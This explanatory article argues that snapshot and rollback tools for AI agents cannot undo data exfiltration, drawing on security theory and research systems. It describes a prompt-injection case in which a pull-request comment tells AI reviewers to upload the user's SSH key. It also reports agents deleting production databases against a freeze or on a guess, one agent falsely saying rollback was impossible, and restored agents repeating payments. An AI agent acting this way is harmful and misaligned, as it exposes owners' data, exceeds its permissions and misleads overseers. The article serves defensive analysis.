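# Data exfiltration by AI agents in production: why undoing an agent's changes does not undo a leak

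## The promise that an agent's mistakes can be undone

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools such as a shell, a database client or a web request. In each action, known as a tool call, the model writes a command, and the surrounding program runs it and returns the output to the model, which then chooses its next step. Many organisations now let agents work in production, meaning on the live systems and data that their users depend on.

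An agent with that access can change or delete data that people need. It can also disclose data, which means passing it to someone with no right to it. A disclosure is exfiltration when the agent sends the data out of the system, whether an attacker arranged it or the agent made a mistake.

Toolmakers have a good way to undo unwanted changes. They save the state of the files (a snapshot) and return to it if something goes wrong (a rollback). A system has recoverability when its owners can restore an earlier state after an unwanted change, and confidentiality when data reaches only those entitled to it. Sellers of agent tools do not always distinguish between the two, and the launch of a small product called Tilde in May 2026 set off a short public argument about the distinction.

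### The launch of tilde.run

Tilde, also called tilde.run, was a hosted sandbox for agents, an environment that restricts which files, processes and network destinations an agent can reach. Its maker, Treeverse, had spent years building lakeFS, a version control system for large stores of data. Oz Katz, one of Treeverse's founders, announced Tilde on Product Hunt, a site where makers present new software. "Let AI agents loose on production. Without the risk," Katz wrote in the listing, *tilde.run*, and explained, "Tilde turns every agent run into a transaction you can roll back." Further down the listing, he wrote about the network, "Every outbound call is checked and logged."

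In a longer statement under the listing, Katz wrote that teams were giving agents access to production with no separate branch to work on and no earlier version to restore. Katz's examples were coding agents that overwrote their teammates' work, data agents that "cleaned up" production storage, and research agents that ran up five-figure bills for paid online services. Katz said Tilde would make such mistakes "survivable". A rollback can restore the overwritten code and the emptied storage, but it does not refund the bills, and none of the examples involves a leak.

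According to Tilde's developer documentation, each run took place in an isolated container with the customer's data mounted as a folder. If the run ended cleanly, all the agent's changes to that folder took effect at once, as a single commit. If the run failed, the data stayed as it was. The customer could revert a commit afterwards, or require a person to approve an agent's changes before they took effect.

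Tilde also controlled egress, the network traffic leaving the sandbox. The product description of *tilde.run* in AlternativeTo, a software directory, lists the network as one of three layers of isolation, along with storage and compute. All egress went through a proxy, a server that relays requests and can refuse them. By default, the proxy blocked private networks, any host outside the customer's policy, and the internal addresses where a cloud machine can fetch information about itself, often including credentials. It logged every request, whether allowed or denied.

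### The objection, and the founder's replies

In a discussion of the product on the site Hacker News on 6 May 2026, one commenter who was friendly to the project said its slogan, quoted as "Run AI agents in production without the risk", was not quite accurate. Even if a tool made it impossible for an agent to delete anything beyond recovery, the commenter argued, there would still be "other risks such as data exfiltration that need to be managed separately".

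A user named esafak pointed out on Hacker News that some of an agent's actions can't be rolled back, such as placing a trade on the stock market. Katz, posting as ozkatz (2026), conceded that rollback "only applies to the filesystem managed by tilde". When someone else asked whether Tilde could undo the deletion of a database, Katz said it could if the database was on that filesystem.

Both answers depend on what engineers may call managed state, meaning the files, databases and settings that a given rollback tool records and can restore. Tilde's promise was strong for managed state, but Katz offered something much weaker for everything outside it. Katz wrote that in a perfect world, every outside system would have a standard interface for versioning its own state, and one could roll them all back together. Without that, Katz could think of little to do except "tightly control outbound requests"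 and make them visible enough for a person or an agent to try to undo the effects. Often the best available step is compensation, a new action, such as a refund, that offsets an earlier one without erasing it.

The maker's answer in the thread described stricter limits on network access than one might expect from the slogan. By default, an agent could make no calls to outside services. Its only way out was the proxy, which let through only requests that the customer had explicitly allowed by host, path on that host and method (roughly, whether the request fetches or submits something). Such a list of permitted destinations, with everything else blocked, is called an allowlist.

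Tilde had controls for both unwanted changes and unwanted traffic, and Katz's own listing mentioned both, so the commenter had not found a missing feature. The remaining dispute was about the headline, because the two controls gave different kinds of assurance. A revert returned the managed files to a known earlier state whatever the agent had done to them. The proxy depended on the list that each customer wrote, and it let through any request to a permitted destination, whatever data the agent had put in it. The headline was a slogan rather than a warranty, and a buyer who read three more sentences would learn that Tilde checked outbound calls. Still, following "Without the risk" directly with a promise of rollback encourages a buyer to assume that the network control was as certain to work as the storage control.

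### Where deletion and exfiltration fall among the aims of security

The commenter's distinction is an old one in computer security. The whole of NIST's *security objective* entry, in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reads "Confidentiality, integrity, or availability." Practitioners know these three aims as the CIA triad. The definitions in common use go back at least to a US federal standard of 2004, FIPS 199, as the citations in InterPARES Trust's *NIST FIPS 199 2004* record show. OpenSSF's *CIA Triad*, a glossary page from a foundation for open-source security, gives them in almost the same words:

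- Confidentiality is "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure".
- Integrity is "guarding against improper information modification or destruction".
- Availability is "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information".

An agent that deletes a customer table harms integrity, because the definition of integrity loss includes destruction, and it harms availability for as long as the table is gone. *Agentic Data Sandbox* (Sofer, 2026) describes how, in April 2026, a coding agent wiped the production database of PocketOS, a platform for car-rental firms, in about nine seconds. A good rollback repairs both harms, but availability means *timely* access, and users go without it until the restore is complete.

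Exfiltration is different because it leaves the original data intact. If an agent reads the customer table and sends a copy to a stranger, every row is still correct and staff can still open the table. The leak harms only confidentiality, not integrity or availability. An administrator who compared the files before and after the run would find no difference.

The table below sorts some of the cases from the Tilde discussion, with the control that would have applied to each.

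| What the agent does | Aim harmed | Tilde's control |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes or overwrites files on Tilde's filesystem | Integrity, availability | Revert of the commit |
| Deletes a branch directly on GitHub, outside Tilde's filesystem | Integrity, availability | Proxy, if the customer's list rules the request out |
| Sends customer records to a destination off the list | Confidentiality | Proxy blocks the request |
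| Sends customer records to a destination on the list | Confidentiality | A log entry |

Rollback appears in one row. The stock trade is missing because it doesn't fit the triad well. A bad trade can cost the owner money without losing, altering or leaking any information, so even the three aims together do not cover everything an agent can do wrong.

Older software could leak data too, but agents are unusually easy to turn against their owners. An agent reads web pages, emails, documents and log files, many of them written by people its owner has never met. If one of these contains text written to steer the agent, the agent may follow it as if the instruction came from its owner. This attack is called prompt injection. One user in the Tilde thread observed that permission to read from any external system opens a new line of attack, and another gave online research by an agent as an example.

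But an agent can leak data without an attacker. A January 2026 request for information on the security of AI agents in the Federal Register (2026) listed among the dangers that the behaviour of "uncompromised models may nonetheless pose a threat to confidentiality, availability, or integrity". An agent that pastes a customer record into a public bug report to be helpful has disclosed it just as surely as one that an outsider tricked.

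### Whether recovery might be enough

The promise of rollback is appealing if serious accidents are rare. In that case, asked one Hacker News participant who claimed no expertise, "wouldn't recoverability and observability suffice instead of sandboxing", at least for most uses? The person who replied partly agreed, saying that backups, version control and manual approval of the agent's actions are probably good enough for casual development. But they added that people tire of the interruptions and gradually widen the agent's permissions, or remove the safeguards altogether, until an unpredictable program has internet access and free access to their computer.

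Suppose a run has probability *p* of a destructive mistake with loss *D*, and probability *q* of a leak with loss *L*. The expected loss per run is then *pD* + *qL*. Rollback reduces *D*, perhaps to the loss from an hour's downtime, so the questioner is right that a team can live with such mistakes if they are rare and easy to reverse. But even a perfect rollback changes neither *q* nor *L*, so the expected loss from leaks stays at *qL*. Observability helps somewhat, since the owner may learn from a log who received the data, but only after it has gone.

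Rollback could also make leaks worse if people who rely on it take more risks. If a team trusts rollback enough to launch ten times as many unattended runs, with the same data and the same network access, its expected loss from leaks goes up tenfold. The phrase "Let AI agents loose" encourages something like this. Nobody in the thread offered evidence of how much teams relax in this way, so the size of the effect is a guess, though its direction seems clear.

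Tilde shut down less than two months after its launch. On 1 July 2026, Katz (2026) explained in *We recently shut down tilde.run* that the company was applying what it had learned to lakeFS Mount, which gives an agent a versioned branch of the data as an ordinary folder. Katz attributed the decision to product focus and did not mention the dispute over the slogan.

Similar claims have outlasted that product. On its page *Production Data for AI Agents, Without the Production Risk*, lakeFS offers each agent its own branch of production data and promises "All the data, none of the risk", explaining that changes stay contained until someone merges them. The branch does contain changes, but it also lets the agent read all the data, which is the most it could leak. Further down, the page also describes controls that let customers restrict what each agent may read and hide sensitive repositories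 from agents that don't need them. These restrictions protect confidentiality by giving the agent less than "all the data".

The page also covers the opposite mistake, isolating the machine but not the data. An agent with free access to the data store "can still cause irreversible damage", so isolated compute needs isolated data too. The argument is sound, and a similar one applies to versioned data. An agent on a perfectly versioned branch can still leak data if it has free access to the network, and reverting the branch won't undo the leak.

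Elsewhere the company has been more exact. In a June 2026 press release, lakeFS (2026) told customers that agents' mistakes "never corrupt production data". The claim is bold, but it names the harm it excludes. In *Give Your AI agent a Versioned Filesystem*, a tutorial on the company's site, Yip and Avneri (2026) warn of "two distinct risks". The "compute risk" is that code reads the wrong thing or reaches the network in unintended ways. The "data risk" is that even well-behaved code alters shared data. They pair lakeFS with another firm's sandbox because, in their view, nobody should trust an agent near production data without both. The labels follow the two products, so a data leak oddly counts as a compute risk. Sofer, writing for lakeFS in August, instead sorts by harm, separating overwritten datasets from leaked data, and says that lakeFS supplies the data isolation but does not replace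 limits on the network.

So the company's own technical writers accept the Hacker News commenter's point. Rollback does turn a disaster into an inconvenience in the cases it was built for. But a buyer who reads that every agent run is reversible still needs to know what that guarantee means for safety.

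## Recoverability: what a rollback restores and what it needs

A rollback needs a version saved before the agent changed anything, and that version has to survive whatever the agent does next. Databases and file systems have long been able to save and restore earlier versions of their own contents. But a single agent task may edit local files, insert database rows and call a web service (*Tracking State Footprints*, 2026), and each of these systems keeps old versions in its own way or not at all.

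### How an agent run becomes reversible

A rollback relies on a snapshot taken before the agent runs. Copying a whole disk or database each time would be slow, so most tools use copy-on-write. A new snapshot is only a set of pointers to the existing data. When the agent later changes a block of data, the system writes the new content somewhere else and keeps the old block, which the snapshot still points to. Creating a snapshot takes very little time, and the extra storage it needs depends on how much the agent changes, not on the size of the database.

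The agent then works on a branch, a version of the data that starts from the snapshot and develops separately. It can read and write there as it would on the live data, while everyone else keeps using the main version. When the agent finishes, a person or program reviews the differences, such as which files it added, altered or deleted. The reviewer can commit the changes to the main version or discard the branch. Discarding is the easiest kind of rollback because the agent never changed the main version.

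lakeFS applies this method to large collections of files in cloud storage. A new lakeFS branch refers to the same stored objects as its parent, so a team can branch a very large dataset without copying it. Merging the branch then brings in all of the agent's changes together, as Tilde's commits did.

Applications are more complicated, since their code and their data have to match. Soto (2025), in *Replit App History*, describes how Replit, a platform where people build software by instructing an agent, handles this with database branches from Neon, a hosting service for PostgreSQL databases. Suppose a user wants to see an application as it was three days ago:

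1. Replit asks Neon for a branch of the database at the exact time of that checkpoint, and Neon creates it without copying the data.
2. Neon starts a temporary database server for the branch, so nothing the user does in the preview touches the production data.
3. Replit loads the matching version of the code from Git, the version control system, together with the agent's memory from that time, and builds the old application in a temporary environment.

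If the user then decides to make the rollback permanent, Replit replaces the current database with the branch. Restoring only the code could leave an application that queries columns the database no longer has.

Replit treats project files in a similar way. In *Inside Replit’s Snapshot Engine*, Brewster and Chávez describe virtual disks that store their contents in Google's cloud and that Replit can copy almost instantly, which gives an agent somewhere to experiment.

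DAPLab (2026), a research group at Columbia University, released two open-source systems, StateFork and Waypoint, to snapshot the whole computer. The group argues that an agent's changes soon spread beyond database tables into the rest of the computing environment. A wider snapshot captures more of what the agent can change, but restoring even the entire machine does not delete copies of data that the agent has already sent over the network.

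### Steps that no snapshot can restore

Jim Gray's *The Transaction Concept* (1981) described this boundary for database transactions, which are groups of operations that a database carries out completely or not at all. Gray distinguished protected actions, which the system can undo if a transaction fails, from real actions, which nobody can undo once they have happened. One of his examples of a real action was operating a cash dispenser. The bank's database can restore the customer's balance, but it can't retrieve the banknotes.

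Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem worked out a way to live with actions that have already taken effect in *Sagas* (1987). They were concerned with long transactions, which lock data and keep other users waiting. Their proposal splits a long transaction into a series of short ones, T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which takes effect as soon as it finishes. For each step Tᵢ that might need undoing, the programmer also writes a compensating step Cᵢ. If the series fails after step j, the system runs the compensations in reverse order, so the whole history reads

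T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁.

Either all the steps from T₁ to Tₙ happen, or the system offsets every step that did happen.

However, compensation is weaker than restoration. If T₁ books the last seat on a flight and C₁ cancels the booking, the seat is free again, but a traveller who found the flight full in the meantime may have bought a ticket elsewhere. The compensating step can also fail, for instance because the airline no longer accepts cancellations, and some steps have no possible compensation.

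*Tracking State Footprints* proposes combining the two methods for agents. Each task would have an identifier, sent with the agent's requests to every database, file system and web service. The program managing the agents would record every change under that identifier. To abort a task, it would restore a snapshot in each system that keeps versions and run a compensation in each system that doesn't. This is a research agenda, not a working product. Its open questions include whether to undo a whole task or only the step that went wrong, and when to let the agent repair the damage itself.

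Another approach is to delay an action until nobody will need to undo it. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, 2002) discusses this as the output commit problem. After a crash, a group of cooperating computers can return to a consistent earlier state, but it can't reverse output it has already sent to the outside world, such as a printed page. Before sending any output, the group must therefore make sure that no later failure can force it back to a point before the output.

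For an agent, the equivalent would be a queue that holds emails, payments and other outgoing requests until the reviewer commits the run. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites evidence that holding external actions in a buffer for checks reduces irreversible mistakes. But the wait is much longer for an agent, because somebody has to judge whether the action was right. A distributed system waits only until it has saved enough information to recover.

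Many actions can't wait that long. A weekly report can sit in the queue until the evening, but an agent that looks something up on the web needs the answer before it can choose its next step. To get the answer, it has to send a request, which may carry data that no rollback can bring back. Holding all output until the end would avoid this problem, but the system would then be useless for much of the work people give to agents.

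### Rollback designed for agents

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Among the harmful cases with a known recovery outcome, 31% were easy to recover from and 29% took substantial effort. The remaining 40% were unrecoverable, with total data loss in 23% of cases and partial loss in 17%. People are more likely to post about a disaster than about a mistake they quickly undid, so the unrecoverable share of all mistakes is probably much lower. Still, many of these users had no usable earlier version to restore.

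Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that sits between the agent and the real disk. Everything the agent creates, changes or deletes goes into a staging area. The agent sees its changes as if they were real, while the actual files stay as they were. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and shows the agent what the command did to the files, and the agent can go back if needed. At the end of the session, the user reviews the overall changes and commits or aborts them. The agent can't do either. YoloFS also asks the user before the agent opens files in sensitive places, because a rollback can't undo the agent reading a secret.

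The researchers tested YoloFS on eleven tasks in which a routine command, such as a code checker or a clean-up script, had a hidden destructive effect. Without YoloFS, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let the damage happen in ten tasks. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight and accepted the changes as normal in the other three. In one of those three, a deployment script had deleted the source code folder, and the agent took this to be part of deployment. The deletion was still only in the staging area, so a user could have rejected it.

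All eleven projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, because the researchers wanted odd effects to be easy to spot. In a large project, both the agent and the person reviewing its work would find it harder to notice three unwanted deletions among hundreds of legitimate changes. Staging doesn't help if that person approves the changes without reading them. YoloFS does give people fewer requests to approve. On 112 ordinary file tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with it (99%) as without it (98%), and needed the user's attention less than half as often.

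The ability to undo changes can also make an agent better at its job by letting it try things. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses this to repair faults in cloud services. Specialised agents detect a fault, diagnose it and try to fix it under a safety rule called Transactional No-Regression, which requires that a failed attempt not leave the service worse off than before. The agents can therefore try one repair after another without adding to the damage. On two sets of test problems, AIOpsLab and ITBench, the success rate of STRATUS was at least 1.5 times that of the best earlier agents.

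Retrying after a rollback can repeat an action that the rollback didn't undo. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers $500 to Bob. A later step crashes, and the software restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it pays again. Banks guard against such repeats by asking for a unique reference with each request. An ordinary program would send the same reference when it retried, but a language model is likely to make up a new one. The bank then treats the second transfer as a separate payment, and Bob receives $1,000.

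In an experiment with a simulated bank, agents restored from a checkpoint made a duplicate payment in all ten trials, while agents that ran without a restore made none in ten. The researchers had placed the checkpoint just before the payment, where a restore does the most harm, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but is little evidence of how often it occurs in practice. It may not be rare, since Zheng and colleagues found reports of problems with repeated or leftover actions in all twelve popular agent frameworks they examined. None of the twelve guaranteed that an external action would happen exactly once.

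They also found that a restored agent could reuse a single-use approval, such as a manager's permission to delete one customer's data, because its restored memory included the approval but not the deletion. Reuse worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine. It failed when the server kept its own list of used approvals, so the owner of the outside service can prevent reuse without changing the agent.

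Zheng and colleagues also propose a more general remedy, ACRFence, which would keep a log of irreversible actions outside the agent. When a restored agent made a request, a second language model would compare it with the log. If the request meant the same as an earlier one, ACRFence would return the recorded response without repeating the action. If it differed in substance, for example in the recipient of a payment, ACRFence would block it until someone explicitly started a new branch. Zheng and colleagues haven't implemented ACRFence yet, and they acknowledge that the second model could make mistakes or be manipulated by an attacker.

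*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between sessions. It finds that researchers have focused more on how agents store and retrieve this information than on how to recover when it is wrong, and calls rollback "the rarest capability". Tests of recovery have begun to appear. *UndoBench* (2026) measures how well an agent recovers from faults separately from how well it does its task, but warns that a good score on single faults doesn't guarantee resilience when failures trigger one another.

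### Where checkpoints stop

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user prompt, and a rewind command can restore the code, the conversation or both. But the checkpoints cover only edits that the agent makes with its file-editing tools, so a rewind doesn't undo changes the agent makes to files by running shell commands. It also doesn't undo most edits by subagents, the helper agents that Claude Code gives parts of a task. Anthropic advises users to keep Git for their permanent history.

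The gap comes from how the software makes backups. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Rewind file changes with checkpointing*, it copies a file just before one of three named tools modifies it. A shell command can start any program, and the command's text often doesn't show which files that program will touch. YoloFS avoids the problem because it works at the level of the file system, which every program must use to reach a file.

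A restore can also leave parts of the system inconsistent with each other. The developer version of Anthropic's feature rewinds the files but keeps the conversation, so the agent's context still describes edits that no longer exist. Rewinding only the conversation is worse because, as Shah and Kathrotia observe, removing turns undoes neither a file write nor an outbound request.

They also report that text can affect an agent's decisions after it has been removed from the request. To save time, the servers that run language models keep intermediate results from text they have already processed. In an audit of 63 cases where an agent had abandoned a line of work, results left over from the abandoned part changed a later decision in 25, even though the request no longer contained the text. Clearing the old results and computing them again fixed every case, but an operator would have to know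 they were there.

Databases often have to be restored separately from files. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, each checkpoint includes the contents of the database, but a rollback doesn't restore them by default. The user has to select an extra option to include the development database, and the production database needs a different procedure.

A rollback can also undo changes that should be kept. Suppose a tool took a snapshot of a database at nine, the agent damaged one table at ten, and someone noticed at noon. Returning the whole database to the snapshot repairs the table but also erases every order customers placed since nine. Zhong and colleagues raise the same objection to file systems that can only roll back as a whole. Zheng and colleagues found that users of the coding tool Cursor complained that undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of others.

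Branches avoid this problem only while the agent's work stays on its branch. Once someone merges it and other people build on it, removing it also means deciding what to do with their work. *Tracking State Footprints* therefore calls for a record of exactly what each task changed, so that aborting one agent leaves other agents' results intact.

Old versions are also kept for only a limited time. When Soto described Replit's system in 2025, Neon typically kept up to seven days of history. Claude Code deletes a session's file snapshots about 30 days after it last saved one, unless the user changes the setting. Most people notice a wiped disk at once, but in about 10% of the cases where Zhong and colleagues knew when the user discovered the damage, the user discovered it only later. If records are slowly corrupted and nobody notices until the eighth day, a seven-day history may no longer include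 the correct versions.

Finally, an agent may be able to destroy the saved versions along with the data. Git keeps a project's whole history in an ordinary folder inside the project, and an agent with permission to edit the project can usually delete that folder too. A crash can also destroy the records if they are kept in the same program as the agent. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) reports that DeepSeek Harness, which keeps its session log in the same process as everything else, lost every session in which the researchers caused a fault during testing.

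### The Replit and PocketOS deletions

Two widely reported accidents show why these details matter. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was building an application with Replit's agent. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent told him a rollback wouldn't work.

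The agent was wrong. In a post reproduced by LatestLY (2025), Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work". The accounts agree that he got the data back but differ a little on how. Fortune describes the recovery as manual, while a magazine article quoted at length in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a Spanish university blog post, credits Replit with it. Replit's documentation would have been a better guide than the agent. According to a passage quoted in The Stack (2025), a rollback also covered "any database changes".

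Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced that Replit had begun to separate development databases from production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but can't change the code. The separation makes a repeat less likely because an agent building new features no longer works with live data. It also helps explain why the ordinary rollback now doesn't change the production database.

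PocketOS, the car-rental platform, came closer to a permanent loss on 24 April 2026. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports for ABC News that a Cursor agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a credential problem while working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. That volume held the production database, but the agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

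The next day, the founder, Jer Crane, reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the same command had also removed all the volume's backups, because Railway stored them in the volume itself. Crane believed at that point that the company had lost three months of reservations and its new customer sign-ups.

Abdelwahab, an engineer at Railway, explains that when a customer deletes a project or volume in the company's dashboard, Railway keeps the data for another 48 hours in case the customer changes their mind. But the agent sent its request through an older programming interface that deleted volumes immediately. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a different customer's volume, deleted on 13 April, a Railway employee confirmed that the 48-hour window didn't apply to deletions through that interface.

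PocketOS recovered because Railway kept disaster backups at another site, which the agent's command hadn't destroyed. On 26 April, two days after the deletion, Crane announced that the data was back. Tom's Hardware (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete. By Crane's and Railway's accounts, the restore took about 30 minutes once Railway's chief executive got involved, so most of the outage was the time it took to reach someone who knew a copy still existed. Railway has since added the delay to the interface that the agent used and to the deletion of backups.

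## Disclosure: why a leak leaves nothing to roll back

PocketOS recovered its data because another copy existed. In a leak, the harm is the extra copy, which is on a machine the owner doesn't control. The owner still has all the original data, so there is nothing to restore.

### Access, disclosure and exfiltration

An agent has access to data if it can read or change it. An agent that prepares a sales report needs access to the customer table, which its owner grants on purpose. If the agent then saves the table in a folder that outside contractors can open and one of them reads the table, that is a disclosure, even though the data never left the company's systems. If the agent emails the table to a stranger, the disclosure is also exfiltration.

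*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data. Even if the computer prevents all unauthorised access, so that the program reads only what the customer gives it, the program can still leak that data to its own author. An AI agent is in much the same position. Permissions control what it can read, but not where the data goes next. Withdrawing the agent's access only prevents further reading.

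### What a rollback resets

A small model makes the limits of rollback easier to see. At any moment, let the world be a triple (S, E, K):

- S is managed state, everything that the rollback tool can restore.
- E is the state of outside systems, such as a bank's ledger.
- K is what outsiders know or hold copies of.

A stranger's copy of a file is stored on some computer and could be counted under E. We give it a separate letter because a bank can reverse an entry in its ledger, but nobody has a list of everyone who has read the file.

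Suppose the tool saves a snapshot S₀, and the agent's run then takes the world from (S₀, E₀, K₀) to (S₁, E₁, K₁). A rollback R does this:

R(S₁, E₁, K₁) = (S₀, E₁, K₁).

Rollback resets the systems that the rollback tool manages. It doesn't change other systems or remove leaked information from the people and computers that received it. Compensation can then bring those other systems close to their original state, for example by refunding a payment. Engineers can also bring more systems under the rollback tool, so that fewer are left out of its reach. They can't do the same with leaked information, because the owner's tools can't manage a stranger's computer or memory.

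Some toolmakers state this limit clearly. *Rewind sessions for agents*, part of the documentation for ADK, Google's agent-building toolkit, describes a feature that returns a session to its state before a chosen request. The feature doesn't restore data shared across an application or between a user's sessions, and developers have to manage any outside systems themselves. It keeps the undone requests in a log but hides them from the language model, which "effectively forgets" them. If an agent leaked a customer table during one of those requests, it could have no record of the leak in its context after the rewind.

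An organisation therefore needs to keep its network log where a rollback doesn't reach. If the only log is inside S, a rollback after a leak destroys the best evidence of what went out. *APPA* (2026), a system for controlling how information flows through agents, avoids this with a history of completed effects that can grow but never shrink.

Programmers run into the difference between S and K when someone adds a file of customer phone numbers to a shared code repository. They can rewrite the repository's history so that the file seems never to have been there. But GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that the file may survive in other people's copies, where the owner can't remove it. A colleague with an old copy can even put the file back by accident during normal work. Resetting S this way may also draw attention to the data, because anyone who kept an older copy can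 compare the two versions and see what the owner removed.

### A leak with an empty list of changes

Suppose an agent has permission to read a table of 10,000 customer records and can send requests to the internet. The rollback tool takes a snapshot. The agent copies the records into a temporary file, sends the file to an outside address and then removes it. S and K change as follows:

| Moment | S, the managed state | K, what outsiders hold |
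|---|---|---|
| Before the run | S₀ | None of the records |
| After the upload | S₀ plus a temporary file | 10,000 records |
| After the agent removes the file | S₀ | 10,000 records |
| After a rollback | S₀ | 10,000 records |

A reviewer who compares the files at the end of the run with the snapshot finds no changes to reject. Rolling back to the snapshot would succeed, but the outsider would still have every record.

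The agent may have deleted the file without meaning to hide anything, since well-behaved programs routinely delete files they no longer need. If it had left the file behind, the reviewer would have had a clue, but a rollback would then have deleted it. Lampson described a similar leak, in which a program creates a temporary file and lets the program's author read it before the file is deleted.

A network traffic log would show the leak as an upload of several megabytes to an unfamiliar address, and a database query log would show that the agent had read the whole table. But a rollback tool gives reviewers a comparison between two versions of the files, which includes neither log.

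### One malicious pull request and four boundaries

UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides from the University of Texas, compares rollback with three other safeguards against the same attack. A user asks an agent to review a pull request, a set of changes that someone proposes for a software project, and to run its tests. The proposed changes include a comment addressed to AI reviewers. Under the pretence of a routine diagnostic step, it instructs them to upload the user's private SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to other computers. If the agent follows the comment, this is a prompt injection. The slides consider four boundaries one at a time:

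| Boundary | Effect on the attack | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Separate working copy with a checkpoint | None | Nothing helps once the key has gone |
| Permission prompt | Shows the user the command before it runs | The user reads it and refuses |
| Filesystem limit | Stops the agent from reading the key | The key is outside the project folder |
| Network limit | Stops the upload | The destination isn't an approved one |

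The checkpoint is the only one of the four that acts after the event. It would have been very useful if the comment had instructed the agent to delete the project, but here the files are undamaged, and restoring them does not undo the leak. The permission prompt comes early enough to prevent a leak, but according to the slides, it fails when people are tired of prompts.

Either the filesystem limit or the network limit is enough to stop this attack. The filesystem limit keeps the agent from reading the key, and the network limit keeps it from uploading the key to the attacker's site. But either limit would fail if the attack were slightly different. In an exercise on the slides, the repository contains a credential for deploying software, so a filesystem limit that lets the agent read the whole project doesn't protect it. The slides also count comments on pull requests as external communication,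 so if the network limit permits the code-hosting site, the agent could still send data out in a comment.

A filesystem sandbox can control what an agent reads, whereas a Git checkpoint only reverses what it writes. The slides list the idea that the two "contain the same failure" among the misconceptions for students to examine. People may confuse them because both concern files.

The example comes from a classroom, not an experiment, so it doesn't show how often real agents would obey such a comment. The slides sensibly recommend letting the agent edit files in its working copy without asking, since the user can undo the edits, and saving human attention for uploads and other actions that send data off the machine.

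### Why confidentiality is harder to check

An engineer can test a restore with a single run by computing a checksum of the data before the run and again after the rollback. A checksum is a short value that would almost certainly change if any of the data changed, so if the two match, that restore worked. The next restore might still fail, but the engineer can test it the same way.

Lampson pointed out that a program that does its job badly leaves the customer with wrong results as evidence, but that after a leak there will generally be "no indication" that anything has happened. He called preventing such leaks the confinement problem, which is how to run a program so that it can't pass information to anyone except the person who called it.

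A program can leak data through files and messages, but Lampson also listed less obvious routes. A program could encode data in the bill it sends for its services. It could also vary how heavily it used the computer, so that another program could read the message from the machine's changing speed. Forbidding the program to call any other program would block these routes only if the ban also covered calls to the operating system, and Lampson considered such a ban quite impractical. The alternative is to find and block every channel, but Lampson doubted there was any rigorous way to find them all in a system of even moderate complexity.

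Lampson was still fairly optimistic, and suggested that a customer who could tolerate a small leak might limit how much information the hidden channels could carry. How much this helps depends on the data. At one bit per second, a hidden channel would take about 463 days to send 10,000 customer records of 500 bytes each, but a little over four minutes to send a 256-bit encryption key.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, gave a precise definition of what it means for no information to get through. They called it noninterference. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. Let w be any sequence of commands from all the users, and let purge(w) be the same sequence with the first group's commands removed. Write out(w, u) for what user u sees after the sequence w. Noninterference requires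 that

out(w, u) = out(purge(w), u)

for every sequence w and every user u in the second group.

For the customer table, the first group is the staff who enter confidential records, and the second is everyone outside the company. The definition requires that outsiders see exactly the same thing whether or not the staff entered the records, so it compares two runs, usually only one of which took place.

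Noninterference is too strict for most real work. An agent that publishes a monthly sales total violates it, because the total depends on confidential sales. Practical policies therefore specify which facts the agent may release. Noninterference also doesn't cover someone working out a secret by combining facts they are allowed to know, a problem Goguen and Meseguer explicitly left out.

In *Hyperproperties* (2009), Clarkson and Schneider explain why the second run is unavoidable. Some security rules, such as "the system may not write to the network after reading from a file", are trace properties, meaning that an inspector can judge the record of each run (its trace) separately. Noninterference is not a trace property, because whether one run is acceptable depends on what the system would have done in other runs. Clarkson and Schneider call rules about the whole set of possible runs hyperproperties.

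They illustrate the difference with a program that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, without any fixed rule for choosing among the three. Whatever the secret is, the output can be 0 or 1. A second program always outputs the secret bit. It leaks the secret every time, yet each of its runs is also a possible run of the first program. An inspector who had only the log of one run couldn't tell which program had produced it.

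To show that a program leaks, an inspector needs two runs with the same public inputs but different secrets and different visible outputs. Researchers verify that a program doesn't leak by reasoning about two copies of it side by side and proving that their public outputs always match when their public inputs do. The proof requires an accurate description of how the program behaves, which is hard to get for a language model. Running an agent twice isn't enough either, because its outputs can differ by chance.

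*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to agents. In its main example, a scheduling assistant is allowed to reveal when its user is free, but not why the user is busy at other times. The assistant is run on two calendars with the same free and busy slots. It offers slot 10 when a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, but slot 11 when that busy slot is a confidential interview. Either offer is fine by itself, but together they suggest that the confidential reason affected what the assistant told other people.

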